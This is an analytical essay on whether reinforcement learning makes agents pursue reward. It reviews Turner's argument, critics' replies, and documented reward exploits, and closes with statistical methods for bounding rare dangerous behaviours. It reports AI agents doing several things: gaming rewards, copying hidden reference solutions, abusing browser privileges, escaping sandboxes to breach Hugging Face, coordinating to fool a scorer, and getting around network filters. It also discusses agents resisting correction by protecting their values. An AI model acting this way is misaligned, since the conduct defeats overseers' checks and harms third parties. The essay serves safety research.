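Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a capable agent would use its foresight to avoid some highly rewarded actions. He disputes the assumption that reinforcement learning produces "reward optimizers", agents that reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO that do not use a world model.

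Part of Turner's argument is that real agents don't meet the conditions of the theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy. If people met them, a learning algorithm could force anyone to become an addict. Suppose a drug would be extremely rewarding but is on the other side of the world. Value iteration would pass that reward back, situation by situation, to where you are now, and the resulting policy would send you abroad to take the drug. Turner argues that an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a capable agent won't explore like that. By the same reasoning, he says, it won't try *wireheading*, which here means seizing control of its own reward signal.

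For agents that learn by trial, such as those that use Q-learning, Turner is right that no real training run meets the conditions. But value iteration, the algorithm in his example, requires no trials. It needs a complete and correct world model, from which it can calculate the value of a drug the agent has never taken. An agent that could predict the reward correctly, and chose its actions by predicted reward, would seek the drug without exploring. Turner's conclusion therefore also depends on the agent choosing by something other than predicted reward.

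He supports this with the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes these changes. Its past training has reinforced putting trash away, so it has no particular reason to want the button pressed. It may even have a reason to avoid pressing the button itself, because it can predict that doing so would train it to press the button and leave trash on the floor.

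In a comment, Turner gives an example with the same rewards as the warehouse example. An agent has always received a reward of 1 for getting raspberries, and it could now go through a maze for a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that the blueberry would train it to pursue blueberries instead of raspberries, it can stay out of the maze. Training then has no data to reinforce going after the blueberry.

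Jacob Cannell, another commenter, finds this combination of abilities odd. He argues that an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can surely also predict the reward, and he would expect a sensible planner to go for the blueberry. Turner answers that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before they knew about the brain's reward circuits. He adds that he isn't sure when an agent would avoid such a reward.

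The argument also depends on the agent learning to predict an action's effects before it first tries the action. Turner considers an agent that presses the button by accident early in training, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict the effects. In the warehouse, a policy that found the bad sequence by chance in its first thousand shifts could learn to repeat it before it could foresee the consequences.

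Even an agent that foresees the results of an action sequence has a reason to refuse it only if the sequence conflicts with the aims it has learned. If the agent aims to get boxes through the warehouse quickly, and the safety equipment slows them down, it could disable the equipment even if it doesn't care about reward.

### An honest agent that keeps away from deception

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, wrote a more detailed story in the comments on Turner's essay. Turner edited it slightly and endorsed it as an account of how an agent could end up not optimising reward. Filan presented it as one plausible course of events and had doubts about it.

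In the story, designers give an agent a reward of 1 when a human approves of its behaviour and 0 otherwise. Partway through training, the agent has earned approval mostly by being honest and helpful, so training has made it more inclined to be honest and helpful than to win approval at any cost. Later it can foresee that tricking the human would also earn approval and that training would reinforce the trick. It decides to stay well away from actions that could lead to deception, so there is never any deception for training to reinforce.

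Filan gives two reasons why this might work. First, deception may be far enough from what the agent normally does, or a small enough part of what it could do, that a rule such as epsilon-greedy would be very unlikely to produce it by accident. Second, cleverer exploration methods use the agent's own value estimates to decide what is worth exploring, so they won't direct the agent towards deceiving people if it strongly disvalues doing so.

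The strength of the distance argument depends on the behaviour. With an epsilon of 0.1, a 12-step sequence with five departures from the agent's preferences is effectively unreachable in a million episodes. But deceiving someone can take a single sentence, so a language model may do it by chance many times during a long training run. Before the model has decided anything about deception, training will reinforce any deceptive answers that win approval.

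Deliberate refusal would also have to be very reliable. For the behaviour to be effectively unreachable in a million shifts, the language model that considers disabling the safety equipment once in 200 shifts could go ahead at most about once in every 500,000 times it considered doing so. If the update from one lapse were large enough, it could make the next much more likely.

The argument about value estimates holds only if those estimates reflect what the agent has come to care about. In many algorithms, including posterior sampling, they are predictions of reward. If the agent can tell that tricking the human would win approval, such estimates will favour the trick. Filan's story works only if the agent has learned preferences that can override a correct prediction of reward.

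### Whether ordinary training already favours reward

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts that training would leave such preferences in place. He argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so he expects training to select the reward-directed policy over time.

Turner replies that reward coincides with many other things. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a red goal, training selects equally for pursuing reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. He also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly aim to maximise it. But Christiano considers the comparison with people weak evidence, because the human brain does much more than search for policies with high reward.

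Christiano also argues that reward and task completion rarely match perfectly, so they already differ in ordinary training data. The agent can learn that pursuing reward scores slightly higher without exploring anything unusual.

Suppose the warehouse counter sometimes counts a tilted box twice. A policy that aims at the counter's reading then earns 1.02 per shift, while one that aims at good work earns 1. Under the two-behaviour formula given earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1, a policy of aiming at the reading that starts at 1% of shifts would become as common as aiming at good work after about 54,000 updates. The bad sequence, with its reward of 100 and starting probability of one in a million, took 101,000 updates. A small but frequent advantage can therefore shape the policy sooner than a large but rare one. If an agent that had learned to aim at the reading could later predict that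 disabling the safety equipment would produce a reading of 100, it would have a reason to disable the equipment at the first opportunity.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks this underrates foresighted exploration. An agent that explored perfectly would have to try dropping an anvil on its head, so designers would presumably want an agent that explores only when it wants to and can think ahead when deciding. Thinking ahead would let it avoid the anvil and also refuse a highly addictive drug.

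Byrnes describes how this could keep an agent caring about its task. Suppose reward and task completion occur together in the agent's first few experiences. It might come to like the task, the reward or both, and he thinks it is generally hard to predict which. If it mostly likes the task, and is by then intelligent and in control of its situation, it may deliberately avoid situations where one occurs without the other, because they would train it to stop caring about the task. Byrnes is more cautious than Turner, concluding only that such an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward.

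Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, finds Byrnes's account plausible if reward matches the task almost perfectly except in a few extreme situations, such as when the agent seizes control of its own reward. He finds it less plausible if small mismatches are everywhere, because the agent can't avoid them all. Byrnes replies that a small advantage in reward doesn't necessarily decide the outcome, since other features of the learning algorithm, such as regularisation, can favour a different policy. The warehouse example fits Byrnes's argument if the counter is accurate apart from one hidden flaw, and Christiano's if it miscounts boxes every day.

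An agent that protects its aims from a dangerous reward could also protect them from correction, so Byrnes does not present his argument as reassuring. He worries that agents might lock in their values before the programmers have got those values right. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues trained models to resist further training by withholding exploration, but found that frontier models did not do so spontaneously.

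### Why capable agents may explore more

Filan doubts his own story because he thinks training should reinforce the habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, at least in complicated environments. He expects this habit to push an agent towards the behaviour with the highest reward among the situations it knows how to reach and handle. An agent with no wish to deceive anyone might drift into subtle manipulation, much as a person who reads a lot about social tricks may become somewhat manipulative without meaning to.

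Turner thinks the habit of exploring would become more selective. If exploring sometimes changes an agent's values in a way it regards as bad, the agent may learn to avoid new things that would obviously do so. Turner himself, for example, is curious about maths and art but not about a life of crime. He isn't sure that the same would happen in an AI.

Oliver Sourbut, an AI researcher, questions whether a capable agent would rely on epsilon-greedy at all. He considers deliberate exploration, including play, designing experiments and reasoning backwards from goals, fundamental to advanced agency. Random deviations are of little use when rewards are rare and each situation can develop in a huge number of ways. If he is right, Filan's distance argument describes an agent too simple to have the foresight that the rest of the story requires. Sourbut adds that his claim is weaker if people can supply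 frequent, reliable feedback, because the agent then has less need to search for rewards on its own.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, challenges the limit Turner put on his essay. He argues that an algorithm without a world model can still train a network that builds one internally. His example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward. If it is the left lever, a simple network with no input learns to choose left. When the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes its weights. But a network that has memory and receives its reward history can learn to switch after a few failures, with its weights frozen.

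The second network behaves as though it were estimating the probability of a swap. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, and the chance of a swap starts at 1 in 1,000. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by nine, so after four failures in a row a swap is more likely than not, and the best choice is the other lever. The training algorithm only reinforced choices that were rewarded, but it produced a network that looks for reward in new circumstances.

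Gwern doesn't claim that this always happens. It depends on the network, the environment, and the amount of data and computation. An agent trained in one warehouse might just learn a routine, but one trained in thousands of warehouses, each with a different counter, would have more to gain from learning to test what makes the reading go up. It could then discover a flaw in a counter it had never seen.

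### Turner's later reply, and what experiments could settle

After Turner published the essay, developers often saw language models earn high rewards in unintended ways, for instance by hardcoding the answers a test expects. Many readers asked him whether this refuted his argument. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In *specification gaming*, the agent finds an unintended way to satisfy whatever produces the reward. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. Turner says his essay concerned only reward optimisation and that almost all the observed cases are specification gaming.

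That supports the essay's claim about motives, but it gives little reassurance about the warehouse. An agent with no interest in the reward signal can still disable the safety equipment to produce an impressive shift, and the people on the floor face the same danger.

Turner has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that an agent would learn to pursue other things before it knew what reward was, so training would have no early thoughts about reward to reinforce. Language models already know the concept from pretraining, so he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

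He has proposed testing this prediction by giving a trained system clear choices between getting more reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting more reward. The prediction fails if a system chooses the reward in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks and also tries to influence the reward signal itself, when its developers neither instructed nor specifically trained it to do so. A stricter version would repeat the test with a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, to check that the system was not just imitating stories about AIs that seek reward.

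Researchers can also test the distance premise by sampling from a policy at several points in training and counting how often it comes near a given behaviour. However, ruling out a rate of one in 100 million would take around 300 million samples without a single case.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Turner's essay, suggested an experiment to test how the exploration method matters. An agent in a grid world has a simple task near its starting point. Later in each episode, an automatic system sets some buttons in another part of the grid, and their pattern determines the reward. In 99% of episodes the pattern matches how well the agent did the task, and in the rest the reward is random. The agent can earn the reward by doing the task, or go to the buttons and set them itself.

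If random button presses usually gave a very bad reward, Steiner would expect an ordinary policy-gradient agent to learn the task but never learn to use the buttons. If random presses did little harm, he would expect a sizeable fraction of such agents to start using them. He would expect a sizeable fraction of EfficientZero agents, which plan and are related to MuZero, to learn to use the buttons even when random presses were harmful, and an agent designed to explore thoroughly to be even more successful. Turner said he would make roughly similar predictions. The experiment would therefore show how planning and exploration affect the outcome, but probably wouldn't settle his disagreement with Christiano.

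The raspberry and blueberry example would test more directly whether an agent declines a reward it can predict. Cannell bets that EfficientZero would go for the blueberry. That result would count against the idea that foresight alone makes an agent refuse, but Turner could still answer that EfficientZero plans using predicted reward and that his essay was about agents trained without a world model. A refusal would also be hard to interpret, because the agent would behave the same way whether it was protecting its preference for raspberries or had failed to predict the reward.

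## Reward exploits that trained systems have found

Trained systems have found reward exploits in boat races, physics simulations and software tasks. In most of the well-documented cases, either the reward rose along the way or the system had already learned enough to narrow the search, so it did not have to find a long sequence all at once. Only a few of these exploits seem to have been found mainly by chance.

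### Exploits with rewards along the way

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course and does not directly reward progress round the track, but the developers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

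Circling for a whole episode takes many well-timed actions, and an agent acting at random would almost never produce them all. But the agent could learn to circle through small changes to what it already did. Hitting one target earns something, hitting a second soon afterwards earns more, and a slightly better turn brings the boat back to the first one sooner. The high average score suggests that by the end of training the agent circled routinely, not just in an occasional lucky episode.

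DeepMind (2020) treats the boat as a case of badly designed intermediate rewards. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*, which means that each one equals the change in some measure of progress $\Phi$. Leaving out the discount factor, the extra reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

These changes add up to zero around a closed loop, so a boat that circled would gain nothing from them overall. The targets in CoastRunners, however, gave reward on every visit. A warehouse counter that gives reward for every passing box has the same flaw, because the agent could send one box round a loop of conveyors. Training would probably find that loop long before the 12-step bad sequence, since every part of the loop gives reward.

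Competition between agents can also supply intermediate rewards. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. At each step, the hiders received 1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Each episode lasted 240 steps, and during the first 96 the seekers could not move and neither team received rewards. The agents could push boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they received no reward for doing so.

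| What the agents learned | Episodes of training so far |
|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | about 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | about 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelter | about 380 million |

These numbers are approximate. Elsewhere in the same paper, Baker and colleagues report that agents learned to lock the ramps after 132 million episodes with the default settings.

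Riding on boxes was a reward exploit. The simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it could move the box from above. To use this, a seeker had to bring a box to the locked ramps, climb a ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter, all within the 144 steps that remained after the preparation phase. The researchers had expected the locking of the ramps to be the last stage. (The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.)

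The seekers had already been using ramps for about 280 million episodes, so they did not have to learn all of this from scratch. Once the hiders were behind walls, seeing a hider for even a few steps earned more reward than never seeing one. Longer training also makes rare behaviours more likely to occur. A behaviour with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance per episode has about a 1% chance of occurring at least once in a million episodes, and a 98% chance in 380 million.

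The stages also depended on the setup. Training never converged with batches a quarter of the default size or smaller, and fewer stages appeared when episodes varied less. A novelty bonus did not produce the same results. When Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching rarely visited situations, the agents moved boxes a lot if the bonus counted only the boxes' locations, but far less if it covered everything the agents could observe.

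Baker and colleagues mention other exploits, such as hiders leaving the play area behind a screen of boxes, but do not say how often these occurred. The reward curve would have been a poor way to notice them, because a new strategy may not make the reward jump. For example, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes.

Language model training can provide similar stepping stones. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a curriculum of tasks that led from flattery to tampering with the reward itself. Flattery is short and common, so a model is likely to produce it early, and training can then reinforce it. If the habit carries over to the next task, the model is more likely to try a slightly bolder exploit. This curriculum tests what happens when easier exploits come first, so it is weaker evidence about whether a model would start tampering if training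 had never rewarded anything similar.

### A bug found mostly by chance

The clearest example of luck comes from Q\*bert, an Atari game about jumping between platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with an *evolution strategy*, which adds noise to a network's weights instead of its actions:

1. The algorithm makes 798 copies of the current network and adds different random noise to the 1.7 million weights of each copy.
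2. Each copy plays one game and always takes the action it rates highest.
3. The algorithm ranks the copies by score and moves the current network towards a weighted average of the best 50.

The noise stays the same for a whole game, so a copy follows its altered preferences consistently and does not dither. The weight of the copy ranked $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln i}{\sum_{j=1}^{50} \left(\ln 50.5 - \ln j\right)}$$

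which gives the best copy about 8% of the total. Only the ranking counts. A copy that scored a million would get the same 8% as one that beat the runner-up by ten points, much as GRPO gives a lone success the same advantage whatever its reward.

In one of three training runs, the network completed the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game did not move on to the second level. The researchers did not know why. That network averaged about 263,000 points over 30 test games, while the networks from the other two runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. After about a fifth of the training, none of the three runs had averaged more than 8,000.

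Even the successful network triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 test games. Its weights were the same in every game, and only the starting conditions differed, because each game began with up to 30 idle moves. A small difference at the start could therefore prevent the exploit. We don't know how many moves the exploit required, because nobody worked out which ones mattered.

Training found this exploit only partly by chance. The network had already learned from ordinary points to finish the first level, which brought it to the place where the bug could occur. Once the exploit was fairly common, selection could easily maintain it. If the noisy copies triggered it as often as the final network did, about 210 of the 798 would have done so in each round, more than enough to fill the top 50.

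The same experiments produced another Q\*bert exploit that was more like the boat's. The agent jumped off the platforms when an enemy was right next to it, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life but earned enough points to gain another, then repeated the trick. Each cycle earned reward, so training could improve the behavior a little at a time.

### Exploits that appear as agents become more capable

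All these cases came to light because somebody noticed odd behaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards for the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic and insulin dosing. They trained networks of different sizes on each reward and checked whether the outcome the designer wanted got worse as the reward improved. It did for five of the nine. In four of those five, the change was abrupt, and networks above a certain size behaved clearly differently from smaller ones.

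In one traffic simulation, a network controlled cars joining a motorway. It was meant to shorten journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged them. Average speed rose because the cars already on the motorway, which were far more numerous, kept moving fast, even though the stopped cars made no progress.

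Stopping a car is not a rare action sequence. The networks set the acceleration directly, so networks of every size had almost certainly braked on the slip road many times during training. The smaller ones probably found the exploit but may have been unable to learn when and how to use it. The abrupt change between network sizes therefore differs from the sudden rise that a rare behaviour shows late in a single training run. Even so, developers who do a trial run with a small network may see no sign of an exploit that a larger one goes on to adopt.

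Longer training and finer control also increased capability. In Riverraid, with a flawed reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first improved the real objective and then harmed it. In one traffic task, giving the network finer control of acceleration left the reward about the same but made the real outcome worse.

Riverraid also had an unintended simulator bug, which halted the plane at the beginning of the level. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and some agents exploited the bug to stay still and keep collecting the survival reward while the game continued. The agents probably found this bug by chance, but it was much easier to reach than the one in Q\*bert. It was available at the start of the episode, and the agents earned reward for every moment that the plane stayed still.

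### Exploits that draw on prior knowledge

A language model can begin training with some idea of what an exploit looks like. In a study of reward hacking that Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model prior knowledge of exploits and then trained it in environments from Anthropic's production training.

Prior knowledge of this kind replaces much of the exploration that a model would otherwise need to find an exploit. If knowing about an exploit raises its starting probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the two-behaviour model implies that training would make it common in about a thousandth of the time. The study is therefore much better evidence about how a model behaves once it has learned to exploit its rewards than about how soon it would find the exploits unaided. But "unaided" is becoming harder to define, because any exploit that people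 describe online may end up in later models' pretraining data.

In some of OpenAI's 2026 training runs, agents found exploits that nobody is known to have given them. OpenAI reviewed the runs after a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its technical report on the incident describes an agent that had to recreate a software library. The agent could send test inputs to a hidden reference copy and compare the outputs. It found a weakness in the setup that gave it direct access to the reference copy, then submitted an exact duplicate. The submission earned reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

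Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a simulated social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, and used them to change the time, which also earned reward.

Neither exploit would have been likely without pretraining. A model pretrained on a lot of text about software has learned what a reference copy is, where systems tend to keep them, and which weaknesses are common. The base model therefore already covered this kind of plan, giving it a high enough probability for training to sample and reinforce it.

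Training then made such plans more common. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating and attempts to probe the environment for access outside the task both increased during the runs that contributed to the incident. Most of the cheating was simple, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the exploits it has observed.

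Broken tasks probably contributed. OpenAI admits that at the scale of its training, it can't ensure that every problem is solvable in the intended way. If a task has no legitimate solution, only an exploit can earn reward. Under an algorithm such as GRPO, one cheat among 15 honest failures would receive a large advantage, and the update would make every honest attempt less likely. The warehouse agent, by contrast, can always earn reward by doing ordinary work.

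### The Hugging Face breach

The breach happened during an evaluation, so it earned no reward that could have changed the models. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to exploit software vulnerabilities and had switched off some of its usual safeguards. Agents got out of their isolated environments through previously unknown software flaws, found leaked credentials on the internet, and used the credentials and other vulnerabilities to enter parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

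The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer.

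METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the search in detail. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

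Agents can find a rare sequence more easily if they share discoveries. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way past some obstacle. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 86%, and that agent can then tell the rest in a single message, without any update to the network. Agents can also divide a long sequence among themselves, each starting from the point another has reached. This has much the same effect as restarting an episode partway through.

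OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked and cared less about stealing the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as METR could tell, there was no such check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

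METR based this on around 1,300 transcripts and the messages themselves, and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse them. If METR is right, this behaviour is closer to what Turner calls reward optimisation than copying an answer would be, though an agent can want to pass a test without wanting the score for its own sake. The beliefs that the agents under study held about the scorer also directed their search, and one false belief led them to attempt something far more elaborate than they needed.

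METR's remit did not cover how training had produced these tendencies. OpenAI traces them partly to its own training runs. In May, agents given tasks they could not complete without internet access began leaving notes for each other in shared software, and some got around the network restrictions. The research model mainly responsible for the breach was trained during that period. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. By the time of the evaluation, the models were therefore no longer unlikely to come up with the idea of a message board.

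The model's instructions and the software it ran in also affected how likely it was to produce a dangerous sequence of actions. In a later test of how often the model would compromise infrastructure, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its public products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

### An exploit that the reward penalised

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* summarises OpenAI's account of another incident, on 20 September, which did take place during training. An agent had to identify a person from biographical clues, using an offline copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried other search engines, which failed. It then guessed which benchmark the task came from, downloaded that dataset from the offline copy and searched it for the answer. When that failed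 too, it tested its network access, found a gap in the filtering, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot outside OpenAI.

This sequence was fairly long, but the agent could see its progress, like the warehouse agent that can observe each correct step. One request was blocked, others timed out, and another returned an error. After the agent lengthened its waiting time, it received the right answer to a test question about the capital of France. It then sent 18 more questions. The agent carried out the whole search within a single attempt, so training did not have to reinforce one step before the agent found the next.

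OpenAI said that the reward "already correctly penalised this behaviour", so the agent probably did not learn this particular trick by being rewarded for it. It may have learned a more general habit of working around obstacles, as OpenAI found in the models behind the July breach, and applied it in a new place. A penalty can make the behaviour rarer only after the first attempt. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

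The company also disclosed in September that agents searching US government websites over the summer had exceeded their instructions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), one group found information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had made public and posted it elsewhere online. The agents do not appear to have disclosed anything confidential. It is unclear whether this behaviour earned any reward, so it may not have involved a reward exploit.

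### The exploits nobody has found

People can only report exploits that some system has found, so published cases are a misleading guide to how well training finds them. Suppose 1,000 training environments each contain one exploit. In ten of them, the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the exploit in each episode, and in the other 990 the chance is 1 in 10 billion. After a million episodes in each environment, the developers would almost certainly have seen all ten of the easy exploits, and there is a 91% chance that they would have seen none of the others. In that case, training would have missed 99% of the exploits, but the developers would know only about the ten it had found.

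The same bias affects which routes to exploits we see. Exploits are easier to find when intermediate rewards or prior knowledge lead to them, so we should expect most known exploits to be of this kind, even if most exploits are isolated, like the warehouse's bad sequence.

Published cases also understate how many exploits training has found, because exploits can go unnoticed or unpublished. OpenAI, for example, recognised some of the cheating in its training runs only when it reviewed them after the July breach. With biases in both directions, we can't use the published cases to estimate what share of all exploits training finds.

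Better evidence comes from tasks where people already know what there is to find. Pan and colleagues knew about all nine of their flawed rewards in advance, so they could also report the four that did no harm. Games also show how much training misses. The evolution strategy that found the bug in Q\*bert did poorly in Seaquest, a submarine game, where most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. PPO failed to find the best policy in 60 of the 155 BRIDGE environments.

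Developers could measure this more directly by planting harmless exploits of known length in their training environments and counting how many the agents find. If they planted 100 of the same kind and the agents found none, they could be 95% confident that similar training would find fewer than about 3% of such exploits.

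## When a catastrophic high-reward behaviour is out of training's reach

Developers who plant harmless exploits learn how often training finds exploits of that kind. If they are worried about a particular behaviour, such as disabling the warehouse's safety equipment, they can also estimate from the policy and the environment whether training is likely to reach it.

### Conditions that developers can check

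| Condition | What to check | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Does the training environment contain every required action and its result? | If anything is missing, the probability is zero |
| Departures | How many steps go against the policy's current habits? | Each one multiplies the probability by a small number |
| Partial progress | Does completing part of the sequence raise the return? | If so, training can learn one part at a time, and the search times add instead of multiplying |
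| Plan | How often does the starting policy produce the plan? | Multiplies the probability of carrying out the steps |
| Foresight | Can the agent work out the payoff without trying the sequence? | Makes the plan more likely, or less likely if the agent objects to its effects |
| Episodes | How many does the run contain? | Multiplies the expected number of occurrences |

For a behaviour that starts with a plan, the expected number of occurrences in a run is

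$$m = N \, g \, q \prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi_t$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes, $g$ is the probability that the environment responds as the behaviour requires, $q$ is the probability that the policy forms the plan, and $\pi_t$ is the probability that it then takes the required action at step $t$. The chance of at least one occurrence is about $1 - e^{-m}$, so the behaviour is effectively unreachable if $m$ is below 0.01.

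Suppose that in one of every 10 million shifts, on average, a language model plans to disable the safety equipment, and that it then makes each of the 12 choices with probability 0.9. Over a million shifts, $m$ is 0.028, so the behaviour is just within training's reach. It would be effectively out of reach if the run lasted only 300,000 shifts, or if the model made each choice with probability 0.8.

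The factors multiply along a single route, but the probabilities of separate routes add up. If 1,000 different sequences would disable the equipment, and each has a 1 in 10 billion chance of occurring in a given shift, a run of a million shifts has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Developers can call a behaviour unreachable only after considering every likely route to it, because a single probable route is enough to bring it within reach.

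Training is certain to miss the behaviour, whatever the policy and however many episodes it runs, only if the environment contains no path to it. If the simulator has no control panel, for example, $m$ is zero. Rewards for partial progress come closest to guaranteeing that training finds the behaviour, since they can cut the search from 244 million shifts to 60. Foresight could shorten the search even more, but only in an agent that acts on the reward it predicts, and Turner and his critics disagree about whether agents do that.

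If developers already know the sequence, they can calculate its probability without waiting for it to occur. They can put the policy in each of the 12 situations in turn, read off the probability of the required action, and multiply the results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the same method for text, because a single pass through a language model gives the probability of an exact sentence. This calculation leaves out every other sentence with the same content, so it gives only a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour. Developers also have to repeat the calculation during training, because the policy's action probabilities change.

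### What a clean record rules out

Developers can't do this calculation for a behaviour they haven't thought of, but they can count how many episodes pass without anything dangerous. The limit on a language model's success rate after a run of failures applies here as well. It is the probability per episode, $p$, at which $N$ clean episodes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

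A million clean episodes are therefore consistent with a probability as high as 3 in a million per episode. At that rate, the behaviour would occur about 300 times if the developers deployed the policy for 100 million episodes. The true number may well be zero, but a million clean episodes are too few to establish that. To be 95% confident that the behaviour is effectively unreachable over those 100 million episodes, the developers would need about 30 billion clean ones.

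Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for such effects. In the warehouse, if a monitor detects only half of the dangerous shifts, the limit doubles to $6/N$.

The limit also assumes that $p$ stays the same, which it rarely does during training. After a million clean training episodes, the limit of 3 in a million applies to the average $p$ over all the policies used in the run, weighted by how many episodes each produced. The final policy may have produced only the last 1,000 episodes, so its $p$ could be as high as 3 in 1,000. Developers can solve this by freezing the final policy and running a million new episodes with it.

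Changes in the environment are harder to deal with, because developers don't know in advance what the policy will encounter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 harmful requests from a standard safety test and used another model to reword each one 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully 5 times in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 times in 1,000 with the worst rewording. Nobody can check the smaller figure by direct sampling, but the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers within fewer samples. Even a very long run of harmless answers to the original request would have been a poor guide to how the model would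 answer the reworded one.

They also found that testing each request once misses many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of 313 requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

One way to look beyond the $3/N$ limit is to use the fact that some inputs are riskier than others. Jones and colleagues measure each input's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in response to it. An input can have a measurable risk even if the model's first answer to it is harmless. Their method extrapolates from the highest of these risks:

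1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each input in a test set.
2. Convert the ten highest into scores, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Fit a straight line, $-\ln n = a\psi + b$, where one in $n$ inputs has a score of at least $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the number of inputs expected in deployment.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts a straight line of this kind under fairly general conditions. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, one in 100 has a risk of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest has a risk of 1 in 10,000.

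| Share of inputs | Risk of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

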